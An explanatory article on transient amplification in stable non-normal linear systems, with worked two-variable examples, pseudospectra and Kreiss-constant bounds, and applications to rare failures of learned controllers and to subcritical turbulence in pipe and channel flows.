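# Transient amplification and rare failures in learned controllers

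## Stable feedback loops that first magnify a disturbance

In a stable system, every small disturbance eventually dies out, but it may first grow to many times its original size. This temporary growth is called transient amplification. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette, 2026) lists fluid flow, ecology and neural circuits among the fields in which researchers have recognized it. Trefethen and colleagues argued in 1993 that it helps explain turbulence in flows that pass the usual stability test. More recently, machine learning researchers have asked whether it also occurs in learned controllers and causes some of their rare failures.

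### States, controllers and the usual test

A system's *state* is a list of numbers that is enough to predict what the system will do next. For a hovering drone, these are its position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn. A *controller* is a rule that turns observations of the state into actions, such as motor thrusts. The actions change the state, which changes the next observation, so the drone and controller affect each other. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, call this a *closed loop*. One of their early examples is the governor of a steam engine, in which spinning balls move apart as the engine speeds up, causing a linkage to close the throttle. The behavior of a closed loop depends on both the system and the controller, so engineers have to analyze them together.

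The exact laws of a closed loop are usually nonlinear. Near an operating point, such as a steady hover, engineers replace them with a linear approximation. Let x(t) be the deviation from the operating point at step t. If the deviation is small, the next one is nearly a fixed matrix times the present one:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

The matrix A already includes the controller's effect. Suppose the matrix of a two-variable system without control has the rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 1.1), so a deviation in the second variable grows by 10 percent a step. A controller that observes the second variable and subtracts a fifth of it at each step changes the 1.1 to 0.9, and the closed-loop matrix A has the rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.9).

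An *eigenvector* of A is a direction in which one step only stretches or shrinks the state, and its *eigenvalue* is the factor. Complex eigenvalues describe a rotation together with a stretch. The size of the largest eigenvalue, called the *spectral radius*, sets the long-run rate of growth or decay, so a linear loop is stable exactly when its spectral radius is less than 1. In continuous time, the loop is stable exactly when all eigenvalues have negative real parts, and the course notes *Asymptotic stability* present this condition as the test of whether a controller "works".

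The formal definition behind the test allows a loop to magnify a disturbance many times over before it decays. Under the definition in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025), the deviation must tend to zero, and for every distance ε there must be a distance δ such that a deviation that starts within δ always stays within ε. Because δ can be much smaller than ε, a loop that magnifies disturbances a thousandfold before they decay satisfies the definition with δ a thousand times smaller than ε.

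### A two-variable example

The closed loop above, with rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.9), is a simple example of this effect. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the loop is stable. A starting deviation of (1, 0) shrinks by a tenth at every step. With a starting deviation of (0, 1), the second variable shrinks at the same rate, but each step also adds twice its current value to the first variable. After k steps the first variable equals 2k × 0.9^(k−1). It rises at first and later decays toward zero, because 2k grows only linearly while 0.9^(k−1) decays exponentially.

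The uncoupled loop, which has 0 in place of the 2, has the same two eigenvalues, and each of its variables decays independently of the other.

| Step | Example loop from (0, 1): first variable | Uncoupled loop from (0, 1): length of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 6.56 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 7.75 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 7.75 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 5.40 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.005 |

The disturbance stays larger than its original size until step 43. At step 50 it is still about a hundred times larger than in the uncoupled loop, although an eigenvalue test gives the same result for both loops. The *peak gain* is the largest factor by which any initial disturbance can grow at any later time. It is about 7.8 for the example loop and 1 for the uncoupled loop, where no disturbance ever exceeds its starting size.

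### Why the disturbance grows

The cause is easiest to see if the two eigenvalues differ slightly. Changing the last entry of the matrix from 0.9 to 0.8 gives eigenvectors along (1, 0) and (−20, 1), two lines only 3 degrees apart. The short deviation (0, 1) is the sum of two long vectors along these lines, (20, 0) and (−20, 1), which point in almost opposite directions and nearly cancel. Each vector then shrinks at its own rate. After six steps the first has length 10.6 and the second about 5.2, so they no longer nearly cancel, and the state has grown to length 5.4 even though both vectors shrank at every step. Later both vectors are short, so the state is short too. As the last entry moves back up toward 0.9, the angle between the lines closes and the two vectors lengthen without limit. At 0.9 only one eigenvector direction is left.

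The University of Oxford's *Pseudospectra Introduction* describes this initial growth as an "evolving pattern of cancellation", which can govern the system more than any single eigenvalue. Embree (2011), in *Pseudospectra and the Behavior of Dynamical Systems*, works through an example of large growth in a continuous-time system with eigenvalues −1/2 and −5 and a coupling of 500. The starting state (1, 1) splits into eigenvector components of about 112 and −111, and by time 0.4 the state has a length of nearly 77.

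A matrix A is *normal* if it commutes with its transpose (AAᵀ = AᵀA), which happens exactly when it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Components along perpendicular eigenvectors cannot cancel, so if all of a state's components shrink, the state shrinks too. *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (Pervez and Locatello, 2026) notes that the greatest possible growth of a normal matrix over t steps is its spectral radius to the power t. Every other matrix is *non-normal*. The example matrix is non-normal because the top-left entry of AAᵀ is 4.81, while that of AᵀA is 0.81.

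The growth can occur without a repeated eigenvalue. Saiprasad and colleagues use a continuous-time system whose matrix has rows (−1, α) and (0, −2), so its eigenvalues are −1 and −2 for every α. From (0, 1), the first variable rises to α/4 before it decays, so a larger α gives a larger peak.

Non-normality is necessary for growth in a stable linear loop, but not sufficient. If the 2 in the example matrix were replaced by a positive number below 0.19, the matrix would still be non-normal, but no disturbance would ever gain length. Length also depends on how the variables are scaled, and Embree insists on using the physically relevant measure. Suppose the second variable in the example were converted from centimeters to millimeters. The starting deviation would then be (0, 10), the first variable would still climb to 7.75, and the state would never exceed its starting length. The loop produces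 the same climb in either unit, but whether that counts as magnification depends on how a unit of one variable compares with a unit of the other. For safety, the natural yardstick is a *failure limit*, the value of a physical quantity beyond which a run counts as failed.

### Learned controllers

A *learned controller*, or policy, is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. It comes from training rather than from a designer's equations. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts the rule toward those that earn more reward. In imitation learning, the program fits the rule to an expert's recorded actions.

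Every weight of that network is known, but the matrix A also depends on the physical system, and *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) notes that "direct" methods train the controller without first identifying a model of that system. The difficulty remains even with a good model. Detailleur and colleagues call an explicit description of such a closed loop generally infeasible, and they cite a proof that deciding stability is NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Exact verification methods exist, but *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) reports that they are hard to scale to large state spaces and deep networks.

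Engineers therefore often know a learned loop only from data and trials. Training uses finitely many samples, but stability has to hold over a whole region. Some training methods penalize instability at the sampled states, though Davydov (2025) warns in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* that this typically guarantees nothing away from the samples. Engineers can still estimate a local matrix by differentiating a simulator or fitting recorded motion. They usually then compute its eigenvalues, which cannot distinguish the example loop from the uncoupled one.

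### Temporary growth, fragility and chaos

A small disturbance can grow into a large departure through transient amplification or through two other mechanisms that look the same for the first few seconds, so the growth alone is not evidence of transient amplification.

A small error can also make such a loop unstable. Replacing the 0 in the second row of the example matrix with 0.005 raises the larger eigenvalue from 0.9 to exactly 1, and disturbances no longer die out. With 0.01 the eigenvalue is 1.04, and in the long run the deviation grows by 4 percent a step until something breaks or the linear approximation fails. The uncoupled loop stays stable under any change smaller than 0.1. *Nonnormality and pseudospectra* (Trefethen, 2018) gives this sensitivity of the eigenvalues as a mark of highly non-normal matrices, so fragility and temporary growth tend to occur in the same loops. In temporary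 growth, something disturbs the state of an unchanged loop and the state returns, whereas in the fragile case the loop itself has changed, through wear, a heavier payload or an error in the model, and the state does not return. An eigenvalue test of the changed loop would detect the instability.

The other mechanism is chaos, in which two nearly identical starting states lead to motions that stay within bounds but remain different. Its standard measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average logarithmic rate at which nearby paths separate; a positive value indicates exponential separation. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found positive exponents for trained policies. In their simulated two-legged walker, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees produced clearly different motion after about 50 steps. Such a walker can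 keep walking without ever returning to the path it would have followed.

Temporary growth can look like chaos in a short measurement. The Lyapunov exponent of the example loop is the natural logarithm of 0.9, about −0.105 per step, so every disturbance eventually dies out. Someone who followed the disturbance (0, 1) for only ten steps would estimate the exponent as +0.20 per step and might report chaos.

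Temporary growth can also contribute to chaos. If the example matrix and its transpose are applied alternately, the deviation (0, 1) becomes (2, 0.9) and then (1.8, 4.81). Each matrix alone is stable, but switching between them returns the disturbance to the growing direction before it can decay, and the deviation eventually grows 5.5-fold every two steps. Sornette, Saiprasad and Troude (2026), in *Non-Normal Route to Chaos*, use this principle to build bounded systems in which every one-step matrix passes the eigenvalue test, yet the Lyapunov exponent is positive once the non-normality is strong enough. They stress that chaos requires the motion to keep returning the disturbance to the amplifying directions, so a single burst of growth is not enough. A nonlinear controller's local matrix changes from state to state, so passing the eigenvalue test at every point visited does not prove that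 disturbances die out.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that temporary growth in stable loops causes some rare failures of learned controllers, and that eigenvalue tests and ordinary trials miss these failures. The closest published statement is narrower. In *Input-Side Variance Suppression under Non-Normal Transient Amplification in Continuous-Control Reinforcement Learning*, Wu (2026) concludes that such growth is an important and underemphasized contributor to the variance of the loops studied. Variance measures the scatter of the state around its average, and the state can scatter widely without the controller ever failing.

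Transient growth causes a failure when it carries an otherwise harmless disturbance to a limit. If the example loop fails when its first variable exceeds 5, the deviation (0, 1) crosses that limit at step 4 and stays beyond it through step 21. In the uncoupled loop, only a deviation that already exceeds 5 at the start can cause a failure. In a real system, the limit may be a wall, a maximum tilt, or the edge of the region where the linear approximation holds. Beyond that region, the system is no longer guaranteed to return to its steady state. Embree raises this possibility for nonlinear systems in general, where a steady state may be stable in theory but a small perturbation may first grow by orders of magnitude.

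The two loops in the table are enough to establish the part about eigenvalue tests without an experiment. Trefethen (2021), in *The physical meaning of nonsymmetric eigenvalue problems*, writes that an unstable eigenvalue changes only "the potential fate of certain trajectories", and then only if the system stays unchanged and unperturbed for long enough. Embree and Keeler recommend that stability analyses routinely report transient growth, much as equation-solving software warns of an ill-conditioned matrix.

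The claim about ordinary trials is much less secure, and the example loop is evidence against it. About 93 percent of starting directions lead to some growth in that loop, so a handful of trials would expose the problem. Something else must make failures rare, and one candidate is the number of variables. In a loop with 100 variables, of which only one pair has this coupling, a random disturbance of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.1 in the dangerous direction, which grows only to about 0.8. A tester would see nothing unusual until a disturbance lined up with that direction. The controller might also rarely visit a strongly non-normal operating point, or dangerous disturbances might themselves be improbable.

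A test of the whole claim would start from actual failures. It would have to show that the loop was stable when the failure began, that the initial disturbance was too small to cause the failure without growing, and that the failure disappears when the coupling is weakened while the eigenvalues stay fixed. It would also have to count the ordinary trials that came before the failure. If the failures persist after the coupling is removed, or if the loop was unstable or chaotic, the explanation is wrong for that controller, even if its matrix is highly non-normal.

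## Mathematical theory: how large the temporary growth can be

Loops with identical eigenvalues can have very different peak gains, so eigenvalues alone don't determine the size of the temporary growth. Mathematicians have several other measures, some of which only detect growth while others bound its size. We can calculate all of them by hand for the example loop, whose matrix has rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.9).

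### One step and many steps

The *one-step norm*, written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which a single step can lengthen a state. It equals the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. In the example, AᵀA has the rows (0.81, 1.8) and (1.8, 4.81). Its largest eigenvalue is 5.50, so the norm is about 2.35. States along the direction (0.36, 0.93) grow by this factor in one step.

If ‖A‖ is 1 or less, no step lengthens a state, and if it is more than 1, some state grows immediately. But ‖A‖ is a poor guide to how large the growth gets. In the example loop, nine steps can multiply a length by at most ‖A‖^9, or about 2,100, while the true maximum is below 8. To grow 2,100-fold, a state would have to point in the direction of greatest growth at every step, but the loop soon turns it toward (1, 0), where it only shrinks.

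The peak gain, which is the largest value of ‖A^k‖ over all step counts k, takes this turning into account. For the example loop, A^k has the rows (0.9^k, 2k × 0.9^(k−1)) and (0, 0.9^k), and its norm climbs to 7.77 at k = 9 before it falls. The starting direction that grows most over nine steps is (0.05, 1), almost purely the second variable, which differs from the direction that grows most in one step. *Beyond optimal disturbances* (2023) explains, for fluid flows, that a singular value decomposition of the many-step matrix gives both the worst disturbance and the shape into which it grows.

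For a known matrix of moderate size, a short program can find the peak gain by repeated multiplication. Explaining in general what makes the peak high is harder. *Peak Effects in Stable Linear Difference Equations* (Polyak, Shcherbakov and Smirnov, 2018) works out the case in which each new value is a weighted sum of the previous n values and all n eigenvalues equal the same number ρ. For n = 2 and the start (0, 1), the peak comes after about 1/(1 − ρ) steps and has a height of about 1/(e(1 − ρ)), where e ≈ 2.718. Moving ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the peak about ten times higher and ten times later. In the example loop, the coupling of 2 doubles the height, which gives an estimate of 7.4. The first variable actually reaches 7.75.

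More variables can make the growth enormous. With n = 7 and ρ = 6/7 (about 0.857), the eigenvalues are smaller than those of the example loop, but Polyak and colleagues found that a start alternating between 1 and −1 leads to a value of about 778,000 at step 42. In the same equation, the start 1, ρ, ρ², and so on decays smoothly. The effect does not require exactly equal eigenvalues, which would be a strange coincidence in a real loop. If all seven are real and lie anywhere between 6/7 and 1, some start with values between −1 and 1 still leads to a value of at least 20,000.

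### Immediate growth in continuous time

A continuous-time loop has no first step, so the counterpart of the one-step norm is a rate. This rate, the *logarithmic norm*, is the largest initial growth rate of any state's length, as a fraction of that length. For a loop whose state x changes at the rate Lx, it equals the largest eigenvalue of (L + Lᵀ)/2. It is also called the numerical abscissa or, in ecology, the reactivity. A positive value guarantees temporary growth, as *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) notes. If the value is zero or negative, no state ever grows in length.

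The matrix that Saiprasad and colleagues use, with rows (−1, α) and (0, −2), has the logarithmic norm −1.5 + ½√(1 + α²), which is positive once α exceeds √8, about 2.83. At α = 10 it is about 3.5, so the worst disturbance starts to grow at 350 percent per unit of time. The peak gain is only 2.56, however, because decay takes over after about two thirds of a time unit. Embree and Keeler (2016), in *Pseudospectra of Matrix Pencils for Transient Analysis of Differential-Algebraic Equations*, also point out that the logarithmic norm describes the initial growth but not how large the growth later becomes. They use pseudospectra to study the later growth.

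### Pseudospectra and the Kreiss constant

The *pseudospectrum* of a matrix A for a small number ε is the set of all complex numbers that become eigenvalues when A changes by a matrix of norm at most ε. Embree (2017) proves in lecture notes that two other descriptions give the same set, apart from its boundary. In the first, a number z belongs to the set if the norm of the resolvent, (zI − A)^(−1), exceeds 1/ε, where I is the identity matrix. In the second, z belongs to the set if some state v of length 1 is nearly an eigenvector, so that Av differs from zv by less than ε. The second description links the set to growth because, if |z| > 1, v grows for a while almost as if the loop were unstable, until the small differences add up.

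For the uncoupled loop, the pseudospectrum is a disc of radius ε around 0.9. For the example loop it is a disc of radius √(2ε + ε²) around 0.9, which is much larger when ε is small. At ε = 0.01 the two radii are 0.01 and 0.142.

The *Kreiss constant* K summarizes these sets in a single number. The pseudospectral radius ρ_ε is the largest absolute value of any number in the ε-pseudospectrum, and K is the largest value of (ρ_ε − 1)/ε over all ε > 0. *The Kreiss Matrix Theorem on a General Complex Domain* (Toh and Trefethen, 1999) describes K geometrically as the greatest distance, relative to ε, that any ε-pseudospectrum extends beyond the stable region.

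| ε | Example loop: ρ_ε | Example loop: (ρ_ε − 1)/ε | Uncoupled loop: ρ_ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.0001 | 0.02 | 0.905 |
| 0.01 | 1.042 | 4.18 | 0.910 |
| 0.0202 | 1.102 | 5.05 | 0.920 |
| 0.05 | 1.220 | 4.40 | 0.950 |
| 0.1 | 1.358 | 3.58 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 2.632 | 1.63 | 1.900 |

The example loop has K = 5.05. In the uncoupled loop, the ratio stays below 1 and approaches 1 only when ε is very large, so K = 1, as it is for every stable normal matrix.

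The Kreiss matrix theorem connects K with the peak gain. For a loop with n variables,

K ≤ peak gain ≤ e n K

In the example this reads 5.05 ≤ 7.77 ≤ 27.5.

Trefethen (2005) sketched a short proof of the lower bound in a conference talk. Outside the unit circle, the resolvent equals I/z + A/z² + A²/z³ + … If no power of A has a norm above M, the norm of this sum is at most M/(|z| − 1). So M is at least (|z| − 1) times the norm of the resolvent for every such z, and the largest of these products is K. The bound is easy to use because any single ε gives a valid lower bound on the growth. Trefethen's example was a scaled version of the Grcar matrix, a standard test matrix, with 50 variables. A change of 0.0001 can move an eigenvalue out to 1.0417, and 0.0417/0.0001 = 417, so some disturbance must grow at least 417-fold in the unchanged loop.

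The upper bound took much longer. Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, recounts that Kreiss's original factor from 1962 was roughly a constant raised to the power n^n, and that mathematicians needed nearly thirty years and at least nine steps to reduce it to e n. Even this bound is loose for large loops. Apkarian and Noll (2019), in *Optimizing the Kreiss constant*, computed a constant of about 135.5 for a 50-variable Grcar matrix in continuous time, so the theorem places its peak gain between about 135 and 18,400. Toh and Trefethen give a variant that is tighter over short runs, limiting growth after k steps to at most e(k + 1)K, whatever the number of variables. For a loop with 1,000 variables, this limits growth after nine steps to about 27K, compared with about 2,700K under the standard bound.

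In practice, the lower bound is the useful one because it can prove that a loop amplifies, although it doesn't show when the peak comes. Engineers can also try to reduce K by choosing the feedback, as Apkarian and Noll do, or they can penalize non-normality during training. All of this requires the matrix, which for a learned loop usually has to be estimated from data. Encouragingly, in simulations with a known matrix, the method of Saiprasad and colleagues recovered the main amplifying plane from short recordings even when it estimated the matrix's individual entries poorly.

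### Why small gain errors matter

Pseudospectra also explain why changing one entry by 0.005 can destabilize the example loop, while the uncoupled loop stays stable under any change smaller than 0.1. The example loop's disc has radius √(2ε + ε²) and touches the unit circle when that radius is 0.1, which happens at an ε of just under 0.005. If the lower-left entry of the matrix is δ instead of 0, the eigenvalues are 0.9 ± √(2δ), so a δ of 0.005 shifts them by 0.1 and puts one of them on the unit circle.

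In the example, the controller subtracts a fifth of the second variable and should ignore the first. Suppose that training leaves it with a slight response to the first variable, which adds 0.005 times that variable to the second. This stray gain is one fortieth the size of the main gain, but it destabilizes the loop. The disturbance (0, 1) then carries the state toward (10, 0.5), where it remains. By contrast, the main gain could fall from 0.2 to just above 0.1 without destabilizing the loop.

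This matters for learned controllers because training usually rewards accurate actions and only indirectly makes individual gains accurate. When the first variable equals 1, the stray response changes the action by 0.005, which would barely affect the average error over the training data. The sign of the error also matters. With δ = −0.005, the eigenvalues become 0.9 ± 0.1i, of size 0.906, and the loop stays stable until δ reaches −0.095.

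Fragility and temporary growth are still separate properties. The pseudospectrum allows changes to the matrix with complex entries, but physical gain errors are real. Trefethen warned in the 2005 talk that the complex version is nevertheless the one that predicts growth. His example is a continuous-time matrix with rows (−1, 10000) and (−1, −1). A complex change with a norm of about 0.02 can destabilize it, but a real change must have a norm of about 1. The loop is therefore fairly robust to real gain errors, yet a real disturbance in its second variable grows almost 100-fold before it decays.

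### Loops that change along a path

The theory so far assumes a single fixed matrix. A small deviation from the path of a nonlinear policy meets a new matrix at each step:

x(t+1) = A(t) x(t)

After k steps, the deviation has been multiplied by k matrices. Their product can grow without limit even if each matrix is stable, as it does for the example matrix and its transpose.

Two matrices that are each stable on their own can produce unlimited growth when they alternate. One example pairs the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) with the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Each has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5 and a peak gain of 2.12, reached in the first step. Alternating them gives a two-step matrix with rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4.25), whose larger eigenvalue is 4.49. A deviation can therefore grow about 1,800-fold in ten steps, and it keeps growing as long as the matrices alternate.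 The growth per step is 2.12, which equals the one-step norm, so the bound based on that norm is exact here, although it was far too pessimistic for a fixed loop.

How fast the loop switches makes all the difference:

| Steps with each matrix before switching | Growth over one full cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 in 2 steps |
| 2 | 4.12 in 4 steps |
| 3 | 2.28 in 6 steps |
| 4 | 1.01 in 8 steps |
| 5 | 0.39 in 10 steps |

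When switches are at least five steps apart, each burst has time to decay, so the changing loop is stable too. A policy whose response varies slowly along its path is therefore much safer than one that flips back and forth.

*Polynomial Norms* (2017) gives the standard measure for such loops, the *joint spectral radius*. This is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any sequence of matrices from a given set can produce. Deviations die out under every sequence exactly when it is below 1. The paper's motivating example is a drone in wind, whose linear approximation is uncertain and keeps changing. Its example of instability is more extreme than the one above, with two matrices whose eigenvalues are all zero but whose product has an eigenvalue of 4.

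Whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1 is undecidable even for two matrices, so no algorithm can answer correctly for every pair. Stability can still be proved in particular cases by finding one measure of length under which every matrix in the set shrinks all nonzero vectors. *Polynomial Norms* works through a pair of two-variable matrices for which this search fails with polynomials of degree 2 and 4 but succeeds with degree 6. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar extension of pseudospectra from one matrix to a family.

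For a learned controller, the joint spectral radius can also greatly overstate growth, because it includes orderings that the loop would never follow. The pair in the table has a joint spectral radius of 2.12 even if the policy switches only once an hour. When engineers know the sequence the loop will follow, the norm of the matrix product along that sequence is more informative.

### The objection from units

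All these norms depend on how one measures the state. Suppose the second variable of the example loop is in units 20 times smaller, so that its numerical values are 20 times larger. The coupling then falls from 2 to 0.1, and the one-step norm falls to 0.951. Every state now shrinks by at least 4.9 percent at every step, and the peak gain is 1. *Polynomial Norms* includes the theorem that a linear loop is stable exactly when some weighted length, √(xᵀQx), shrinks at every step. Any stable loop with a fixed matrix therefore has a measure of length under which there is no temporary growth.

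*Resistive tearing* (2024), a numerical study of an instability in magnetized plasma, found much larger growth in the ordinary root-mean-square measure than in energy. Some disturbances that grew strongly in the first measure grew much less in energy, or not at all, because energy was only moving between components of the flow and the magnetic field. *The non-modal onset of the tearing instability* (2018) recommends using a measure with a clear physical meaning.

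For questions of safety, this recommendation answers most of the objection. In either unit of the second variable, the same physical disturbance carries the first variable to 7.75, past a failure limit of 5. The right measure is therefore the gain from the disturbances that can actually occur to the quantity that has a failure limit:

G = the largest value of |c A^k d| over all steps k and all possible disturbances d

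Here c is a row of numbers that selects the quantity that has the limit. If the first variable has the limit and disturbances of up to size s affect only the second, then G = 7.75s, so disturbances of up to 0.645 keep the first variable within a limit of 5. A change of units alters c, A and d together but does not change G.

This measure can also show no amplification in a loop where a general norm shows some. Apkarian and Noll give the continuous-time matrix with rows (−2, 0) and (3, −1), which temporarily lengthens some states. If disturbances affect only the first variable, and only that variable matters, the gain is 1 because the variable simply decays. Epidemiologists also have to choose which variables count when they ask whether a disease that will eventually die out can first cause an outbreak. In *Epidemicity conditions in spatial models of infectious diseases*, Gatto, Trevisin and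 colleagues (2025) track only the infected groups. They call the choice of output subjective and point out that it can change the answer. An engineer with a known failure limit has less freedom in choosing the output.

A raw state vector may mix angles, speeds and a network's internal activations, so a large peak gain computed from it is weak evidence of danger unless someone has scaled the variables to realistic disturbances and limits. The size of the change that destabilizes a loop also depends on the units. In the example loop it is 0.005 in the original units and 0.1 in the new ones, although the product of the two couplings is the same (2 × 0.005 = 0.1 × 0.1). An engineer therefore has to compare the critical change with the controller's actual gain errors in the same units.

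This objection does not apply to the alternating matrices. Their two-step product has an eigenvalue of 4.49 in every system of units, so no measure of length can shrink under both matrices.

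## Fluid experiments: turbulence in flows that eigenvalues call stable

Fluid flow provides the best laboratory evidence that a system can leave its steady state after a small disturbance even when its eigenvalues indicate stability. Slow flow of water through a pipe is laminar, meaning that the water moves in smooth parallel layers. At higher speeds the flow is usually turbulent, with irregular swirls of many sizes. The main predictor of turbulence is the *Reynolds number*, R = UL/ν, where U is a typical speed, L is a typical width and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. In a pipe 20 millimeters wide, water reaches R = 2,000 at about 10 centimeters per second.

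Researchers apply the eigenvalue test to a flow by taking the laminar state as the operating point. For several standard flows, the results disagree badly with experiments. Two examples are plane Poiseuille flow, in which pressure pushes fluid between two fixed plates, and plane Couette flow, in which the plates slide past each other and drag the fluid along.

| Flow | Eigenvalues predict instability from | Turbulence appears from about |
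|---|---|---|
| Plane Poiseuille | R = 5,772 | R = 1,000 |
| Plane Couette | never | R = 350 |
| Round pipe | never | R = 2,000 |

*Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues, 1993) gives the figures for the plates, and *Low-dimensional models of subcritical transition to turbulence* (Baggett and Trefethen, 1997) gives those for the pipe. U and L are defined differently for each flow, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

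Laminar flow can persist above the values in the last column. With great care, experimenters have kept pipe flow laminar up to about R = 100,000. Lord Kelvin suggested an explanation in 1887: the laminar state is always stable, but the disturbances it can survive become smaller as R rises.

Eigenvalues correctly predict the onset of instability in some other flows, such as a layer of fluid heated from below, or fluid between a rotating inner cylinder and a fixed outer one. The linear equations for those flows are normal, whereas the equations for flow between plates are very far from normal, which is a good reason to suspect transient amplification.

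### Vortices and streaks

The disturbance that grows most in these flows is close to a *streamwise vortex*, a long roll of fluid that turns about an axis parallel to the flow. It carries slow fluid into faster regions and fast fluid into slower ones. The displaced fluid keeps much of its old speed for a while, so it forms a *streak*, a long band that is slower or faster than its surroundings. A very weak vortex can build a strong streak because it moves fluid for a long time before viscosity stops it.

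The vortex corresponds to the second variable of the example loop and the streak to the first. In the linear equations, the streak does not feed back into the vortex.

Many earlier analyses left out streamwise vortices because they considered only two-dimensional disturbances. Squire proved in 1933 that if a three-dimensional disturbance has an unstable eigenvalue, some two-dimensional disturbance has one at a lower R, so researchers looking for unstable eigenvalues could ignore the third dimension.

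Published growth factors for these flows differ by orders of magnitude, partly because they measure different quantities. The *amplitude* of a disturbance is essentially its root-mean-square velocity. Its *energy* is the square of the amplitude, so a 12-fold growth in amplitude is a 144-fold growth in energy. *Resonant amplification* compares a sustained vibrating force with the steady motion it produces, so it does not describe the growth of an initial disturbance.

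For Couette flow, Trefethen and colleagues computed a maximum amplitude growth of R/29.1 and a resonant amplification of (R/8.12)². The corresponding formulas for plane Poiseuille flow are R/71.5 and (R/17.4)². For the pipe, Trefethen, Trefethen and Schmid (1999), in *Spectra and pseudospectra for pipe Poiseuille flow*, found an amplitude growth of 84.9 at R = 10,000, rising in proportion to R, and a resonant amplification of about 0.0012R². At the Reynolds numbers where turbulence first appears, these formulas give:

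| Flow | R | Growth in amplitude | Growth in energy | Resonant amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane Couette | 350 | 12 | 145 | 1,860 |
| Plane Poiseuille | 1,000 | 14 | 196 | 3,300 |
| Round pipe | 2,000 | 17 | 288 | 4,800 |

Resonant amplification is so large because it multiplies two factors that are each proportional to R. One is the time over which the vibration supplies energy before viscosity removes it, and the other comes from transient growth. A normal system with the same slowest decay rate as Couette flow at R = 350 would have a resonant amplification of only about 142. The 1993 paper's best-known figure, a factor of about 100,000, is also for resonant amplification. In plane Poiseuille flow at R = 5,000, resonant amplification is about 83,000, but an initial disturbance grows at most 70-fold in amplitude.

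Strong amplification again comes with eigenvalues that are sensitive to small changes in the equations. Plane Poiseuille flow at R = 5,000 is stable according to its eigenvalues, but a change of norm 0.000012 in its linear equations can make it unstable. In a reduced 20-variable version of the problem, about 90 percent of random changes of norm 0.001 caused instability.

The amplitude growth in the table is only about twice the peak gain of the example loop. According to the linear equations, a disturbance that starts at a ten-thousandth of the flow speed would grow to less than two thousandths and then decay. Linear growth therefore cannot explain lasting turbulence unless something renews the disturbance.

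### How temporary growth becomes permanent

Trefethen and colleagues illustrated such a renewal with a model of two variables. In the notation of Baggett and Trefethen, it is

du/dt = −u/R + v − s v

dv/dt = −2v/R + s u

Here v represents the vortex, u represents the streak, and s = √(u² + v²) is the size of the whole disturbance. Without the terms that contain s, the model is linear and stable, with eigenvalues −1/R and −2/R. A vortex of size 1 then builds a streak that peaks at R/4 and dies out.

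The terms with s add no energy, because together they contribute 2u(−sv) + 2v(su) = 0 to the rate of change of u² + v². They only rotate the state, which turns some of the streak back into vortex. The new vortex can build more streak, using energy from the linear part.

Whether the disturbance survives depends on its starting size. The model was started with pure vortices of different sizes to find the smallest one that did not die out.

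| R | Largest linear growth | Threshold size of the vortex | Threshold × R³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 3.18 | 0.00341 | 6.66 |
| 25 | 6.28 | 0.000422 | 6.59 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 0.0000527 | 6.59 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 0.00000658 | 6.58 |

Doubling R doubles the linear growth but divides the threshold by eight. At R = 100, a vortex that starts just above the threshold grows about 150,000 times, into a disturbance of size close to 1. Linear growth accounts for a factor of only 25, and the nonlinear terms supply no energy.

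The cubic law follows from a short estimate for a vortex of initial size ε:

1. Over a time of about R, the vortex builds a streak of size about Rε.
2. The nonlinear term s u turns this streak back into vortex at a rate of about (Rε)², because s and u are both about Rε.
3. The streak lasts for a time of about R, so the returned vortex has a size of about R × (Rε)² = R³ε².
4. The disturbance renews itself if the returned vortex is at least as large as the original one. This requires R³ε² ≥ ε, or ε ≥ 1/R³.

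At R = 100, a vortex of size 10⁻⁶ produces a streak of size 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which leads to a new vortex of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, or 6 percent of the original size. A vortex of size 10⁻⁴ leads to a new one about six times as large, so the second round starts with a larger vortex than the first.

A change of units makes the argument more exact. For small disturbances, s is nearly equal to u once the streak has formed. If we write u = x/R², v = y/R³ and t = Rτ, the model becomes

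dx/dτ = −x + y

dy/dτ = −2y + x²

R no longer appears, so the threshold for y must be a fixed number. According to the table, it is about 6.6, so the threshold for v is about 6.6/R³.

The rescaled equations also have an unstable balance point at x = y = 2, where the disturbance neither grows nor decays. A disturbance exactly at the threshold approaches this point, while a slightly weaker one eventually dies out and a slightly stronger one escapes.

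The exponent of −3 depends on the form of the nonlinear term. If the rotation in the two-variable model goes the other way, the feedback fails. Baggett and Trefethen consider this failure peculiar to two dimensions, because in a similar model with three variables almost any choice of nonlinear coefficients leads to escape at high enough R.

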